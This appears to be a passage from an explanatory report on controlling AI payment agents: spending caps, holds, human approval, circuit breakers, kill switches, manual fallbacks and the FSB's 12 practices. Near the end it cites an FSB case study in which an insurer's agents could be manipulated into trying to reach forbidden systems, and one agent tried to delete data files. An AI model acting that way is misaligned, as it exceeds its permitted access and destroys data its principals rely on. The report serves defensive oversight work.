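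A £200 cap would suit many shoppers, but it would stop the bakery's agent from paying an £840 flour bill. Firms need higher caps, which increase the possible loss. A thousand manufacturers' agents with daily caps of £100,000 could send £100 million, five times as much as the 100,000 shoppers' agents could. Regulators who want to limit the damage from a shared flaw would need to know the combined caps of all the agents it could affect, a total that no single firm can see.

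Holds cause more inconvenience. If each of the 100,000 agents pays a new seller once a month, the hold delays about 3,300 honest payments a day. Sellers would probably wait for the money before sending the goods, and agents would lose some of the advantage of finding unfamiliar shops.

Paying new sellers by card avoids much of this delay, because the shopper can dispute the charge later. But cancelling payments before they go out is much easier than reversing them. In the half-hour attack without a cap, the agents make three million payments, and customers might have to dispute each one. Holds are most useful for instant transfers and stablecoins, where there may be no dispute process.

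Since October 2024, British payment firms have been able to hold a payment for up to an extra 72 hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Holding every payment to a new payee would also catch fraudulent payments that look normal, but it would delay many more legitimate ones.

### Human approval at high volume

People could also check payments before they are sent. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, suggested in the June draft of *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) that one or two people approve agents' transactions above a certain value. It also suggested that firms could deny agents direct access to payment systems and have a person carry out each payment.

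Human approval works for a few large payments, but in the mass attack the agents order 100,000 payments a minute. If checking each one takes 30 seconds, a payment company would need 50,000 people. Requiring approval only above £1,000 would solve the staffing problem but catch none of the £50 payments. A better trigger would be the agent's total for the day, so that its fifth £50 payment, for example, could need approval.

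The FSB's final guidance, published in October, advises firms to set "clear, risk-based triggers" for approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The guidance also calls for more intensive oversight of riskier uses. Earlier in the year, executives at the Bank of England and the FSB had suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more than having a person approve each decision, according to Alexander's *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (2026).

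Payment is only the last step of an agent's work. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports the FSB's concern that an agent may take hundreds of steps towards a goal and make a mistake at any of them. Firms may therefore need a second AI system, preferably built on a different model, to monitor the first.

People may also approve requests without reading them. The FSB's draft advised firms to investigate when staff always accept an agent's recommendations. Stephen T, an individual who responded to the draft, warned that attackers could exploit this habit by sending many harmless requests first. The concern is plausible, but he did not say it had happened.

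Even careless approval can help detect a mass attack. Suppose each of the 100,000 principals has to approve her own agent's payments, and 999 in 1,000 tap yes without looking. The other 100 would refuse in the first minute, and their complaints could lead the payment company to stop the attack before the half-hour was up. Independent reviewers help because they are unlikely to all make the same mistake, whereas a single automatic approver could repeat one mistake on every payment.

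### Limits on the total

A circuit breaker automatically pauses activity when a limit is crossed. Unlike a cap on each agent, it can respond to an unusual total across agents even when every agent's payments are within its mandate.

Suppose one provider's agents normally send £1 million a minute, and a breaker pauses them if the total reaches £3 million in any minute. The mass attack adds £5 million a minute, so the breaker trips after about 30 seconds, by which time the attacker has received £2.5 million. But an attacker who knows the limit could stay just below it by taking almost £2 million a minute, or nearly £60 million in half an hour.

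A breaker that covers only payments to new payees works better. If these payments are normally 5% of the total, they come to £50,000 a minute. A breaker set at three times this amount would let an attacker take up to £100,000 a minute on top of normal payments, or £3 million in half an hour. A false alarm would stop only payments to new payees, so firms could keep paying their usual suppliers. The limit would have to be higher on busy shopping days, so an attacker could choose one of those days.

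Someone has to be able to see the attack's total payments across all banks. If the 100,000 agents are split equally among the customers of 20 banks, each bank sees £250,000 a minute, which a large bank might not notice. The agents' provider would see the whole attack if it recorded payments. The operator of a payment scheme would see all the payments, but might not know which came from agents.

Trading pauses offer only mixed evidence for pausing payments, since prices recovered after the 2010 pause but perhaps not because of it. Davidovic and Tourpe add that safeguards for automated trading depend on regulated firms and central control, which may be missing when agents work across many platforms. A pause in payments helps only if someone uses the time to find the fault and cancel the bad payments.

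### Switching agents off

A kill switch lets a person stop agents when automatic limits aren't enough. It can prevent further losses within seconds, even if nobody yet understands the attack.

A switch that shuts off AI agents can also cause the outage people fear. Minutes of the Bank of England's AI Consortium, which brings the Bank together with firms and outside experts, record a warning that stopping one AI system could also stop payments. If a bank releases its large payments through agents, the switch might block wages and house purchases along with fraud. An attacker could cause this disruption without stealing anything if a false alarm persuaded someone to use the switch.

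Davidovic and Tourpe also warn that a badly designed switch can become a single point of failure and give attackers another way in. They recommend distributing control over several parts of the payment system, making clear who may act, and responding in stages that confine the damage. The options in the FSB's draft likewise range from complete shutdown to a gradual handover from software to people.

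For the mass attack, the first stage might stop payments to new payees. The second could stop all payments by agents running the affected version of the software, while other agents carried on. Dividing control can delay the response, and an operator who needs three colleagues to agree may act too late.

Caps make that delay less dangerous. Without a cap, another £50 million could leave while the operator spends ten minutes confirming an alarm. With the £200 cap, the day's losses can't exceed £20 million, so the operator has more time to find out which agents are affected before stopping any wage payments.

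### Backups and work by hand

A switch that shuts off agents is also easier to use if payments can continue without them. The FSB's draft tells financial firms that use outside AI for important, high-risk work to plan for losing that AI, perhaps by arranging an alternative provider or keeping the ability to do the work manually.

Alternative providers may not have enough capacity to take on all of a failed provider's customers. Suppose one provider serves 40% of firms and three others serve 20% each. If the large provider fails and its customers divide evenly among the others, each has to handle two thirds more work immediately.

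Using a variety of systems limits how many agents one flaw can affect. If ten unrelated systems each ran a tenth of the 100,000 agents, one flaw would expose £2 million under the cap instead of £20 million. Firms can also vary their automatic rules, which helped more than a mix of providers in Kohli's simulation. For payments, firms could stop their agents at different fraud scores, so that one misleading score doesn't halt all the agents.

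To maintain a manual fallback, firms must keep paying staff who can do the work that software normally does, which can seem wasteful for years. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists the loss of workers' skills among the risks the FSB identified.

Practice is the only good way to find out whether the fallback works. The bakery could pay its bills by hand for one day every three months, and would soon learn whether anyone still had the bank login and the suppliers' phone numbers. Large firms can rehearse worse events. In 2026, a British group of banks and authorities added AI attacks to its practice scenarios, including one in which a criminal uses AI agents to create staff accounts inside a financial firm and steal through them. Such exercises show where a plan fails, but they can't test what happens when thousands of firms switch to manual work on the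 same day and all phone their banks.

### Telling other firms what happened

Complaints are a better warning when firms combine them. If the 100 people who refuse a payment in the first minute use 20 different banks, each bank receives about five complaints, which may look like ordinary fraud. Combined, the complaints would show that the payments involve the same agent and perhaps the same receiving accounts. Without caps, stopping the attack one minute sooner would save £5 million.

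The FSB wants financial firms to share incidents, near misses and lessons through secure channels, such as the centres where banks already exchange information about cyberattacks. The recovery of the $6 million that the Oregon city office lost to ordinary fraud is some evidence that this can work.

Firms would also need to describe incidents the same way. In its response to the FSB, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company proposed shared categories for what failed, how it failed and what the consequences were. It also suggested measuring how long firms take to detect, contain and reverse errors. Those times would help test whether agents slow an economy's recovery, which loss totals alone can't show.

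Sharing warnings about attacks costs less than holding payments, but firms may keep quiet to avoid embarrassment or legal claims. A detailed warning could also help other criminals before everyone has fixed the flaw. Much of the early evidence would come from outside banking. A shop or an agent provider might notice an attack first, and guidance for financial firms doesn't require either of them to tell a bank.

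### The FSB's 12 practices

The FSB published the final version of its guidance on 15 October 2026. Its first four practices concern the whole firm, and the other eight concern particular uses of AI.

| Practice | What the firm should do |
|---|---|
| 1. Strategic direction and oversight | Fit its use of AI to its strategy and the risks it is willing to take |
| 2. Governance and accountability | Make clear who is responsible |
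| 3. AI risk management | Include AI in its existing risk controls and record where it uses AI |
| 4. Organisational adaptability | Update its skills and controls as AI changes |
| 5. Risk assessment | Assess each use before it starts and while it continues |
| 6. Technology selection | Choose systems that suit the task and its risks |
| 7. Data governance | Keep data accurate, complete and secure |
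| 8. Explainability and transparency | Understand how a system reaches its results, or add controls where it can't |
| 9. Performance management | Test and monitor systems regularly |
| 10. Human oversight | Match supervision to the system's risk and autonomy |
| 11. Cyber and ICT security | Test for AI-related attacks, share information and use suitable protections |
| 12. Third-party risk management | Manage its dependence on outside providers and plan for disruption |

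DIGIT reports that the practices are voluntary and that firms can adapt them to their size and risks. One of the FSB's case studies supports the advice on testing. Before putting its AI agents to work, a large life insurer found that people could manipulate them into trying to enter systems the agents weren't allowed to use, and that one agent tried to delete data files.

The FSB also removed the June draft's suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees". According to The Express Tribune, the FSB now warns that agents don't reason like people and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. This is an improvement for payments, because a firm that trusts an agent as it would an experienced clerk may give it the same authority.

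The 12 practices in the FSB's draft mostly address each firm's own risks. Only the last two deal at any length with risks that firms share, and even under those, each firm assesses its own dependence. A hundred banks could follow all 12 and still choose the same provider, because none of them would be responsible for how many banks relied on it. When the draft came out, the FSB said it had not developed the practices to address recent risks from the most advanced AI models, although some of the practices would help.

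American guidance has a similar gap. In November the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners that uses "super intelligence" for what American law calls artificial intelligence. The framework doesn't require a bank to add up its AI risks, let alone compare them with other banks'. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's note, explains that the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks. The OCC does advise examiners that controls could grow stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow. It says a simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts. It also wants banks to contain failures while critical work continues.

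### When the defenders use AI

Banks and software companies can use AI too, and it may help them more than it helps attackers. Card networks use AI to assess the risk of a payment within milliseconds, which is fast enough to stop it before it goes through. British banks block most attempted unauthorized fraud, although their figures don't separate AI's contribution from that of other checks.

Fraud detection has to allow for honest payments that look strange. Suppose agents make a million payments a day, of which 100 are fraudulent, and a detector catches 90 of the frauds but wrongly flags one honest payment in 1,000. It will stop about 1,000 honest payments a day, or about 11 for every fraud it catches. The same detector would make the mass attack obvious, because it would flag 90,000 of the 100,000 fraudulent payments made in the first minute. But if the attacker had found a kind of payment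 that the detector always missed, alarms might not increase, and every bank with the same detector would miss the attack.

Agents may also make today's fraud detectors less accurate. Davidovic and Tourpe warn that traditional fraud models rely on patterns in human behaviour and become ineffective when agents start the transactions. A purchase at four in the morning may be suspicious for a person but normal for an agent. Signed mandates could partly compensate if the bank can see them in time.

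AI can also help programmers find and repair security flaws sooner. The FSB warns that it also helps attackers find them, which may shorten the time firms have to install a fix. Its draft suggests temporary protections, such as software that blocks attempts to exploit a known flaw while programmers prepare the repair. It also notes that fewer AI tools exist for recovering from incidents, so AI may so far have helped more with preventing incidents than with getting payments running again.

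Computer-checked proofs could remove some flaws before attackers find them. A proof shows that a program has a stated property under every condition the proof covers, while ordinary tests cover only some of those conditions. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written computer-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. Such work used to be very slow, and verifying seL4, the core of a secure operating system, took 20 person-years.

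If proofs become this much cheaper, payment companies could use them to verify the small programs that enforce caps, reject reused mandates and hold payments to new payees. That would make it less dangerous for thousands of firms to rely on the same program. Louck and colleagues already have computer-checked proofs for some of the rules that keep their AP2 agent from reaching another customer's payment details. Those proofs assume that the wallet provider and the payment processor are honest, and they don't cover sellers' false claims about stock.
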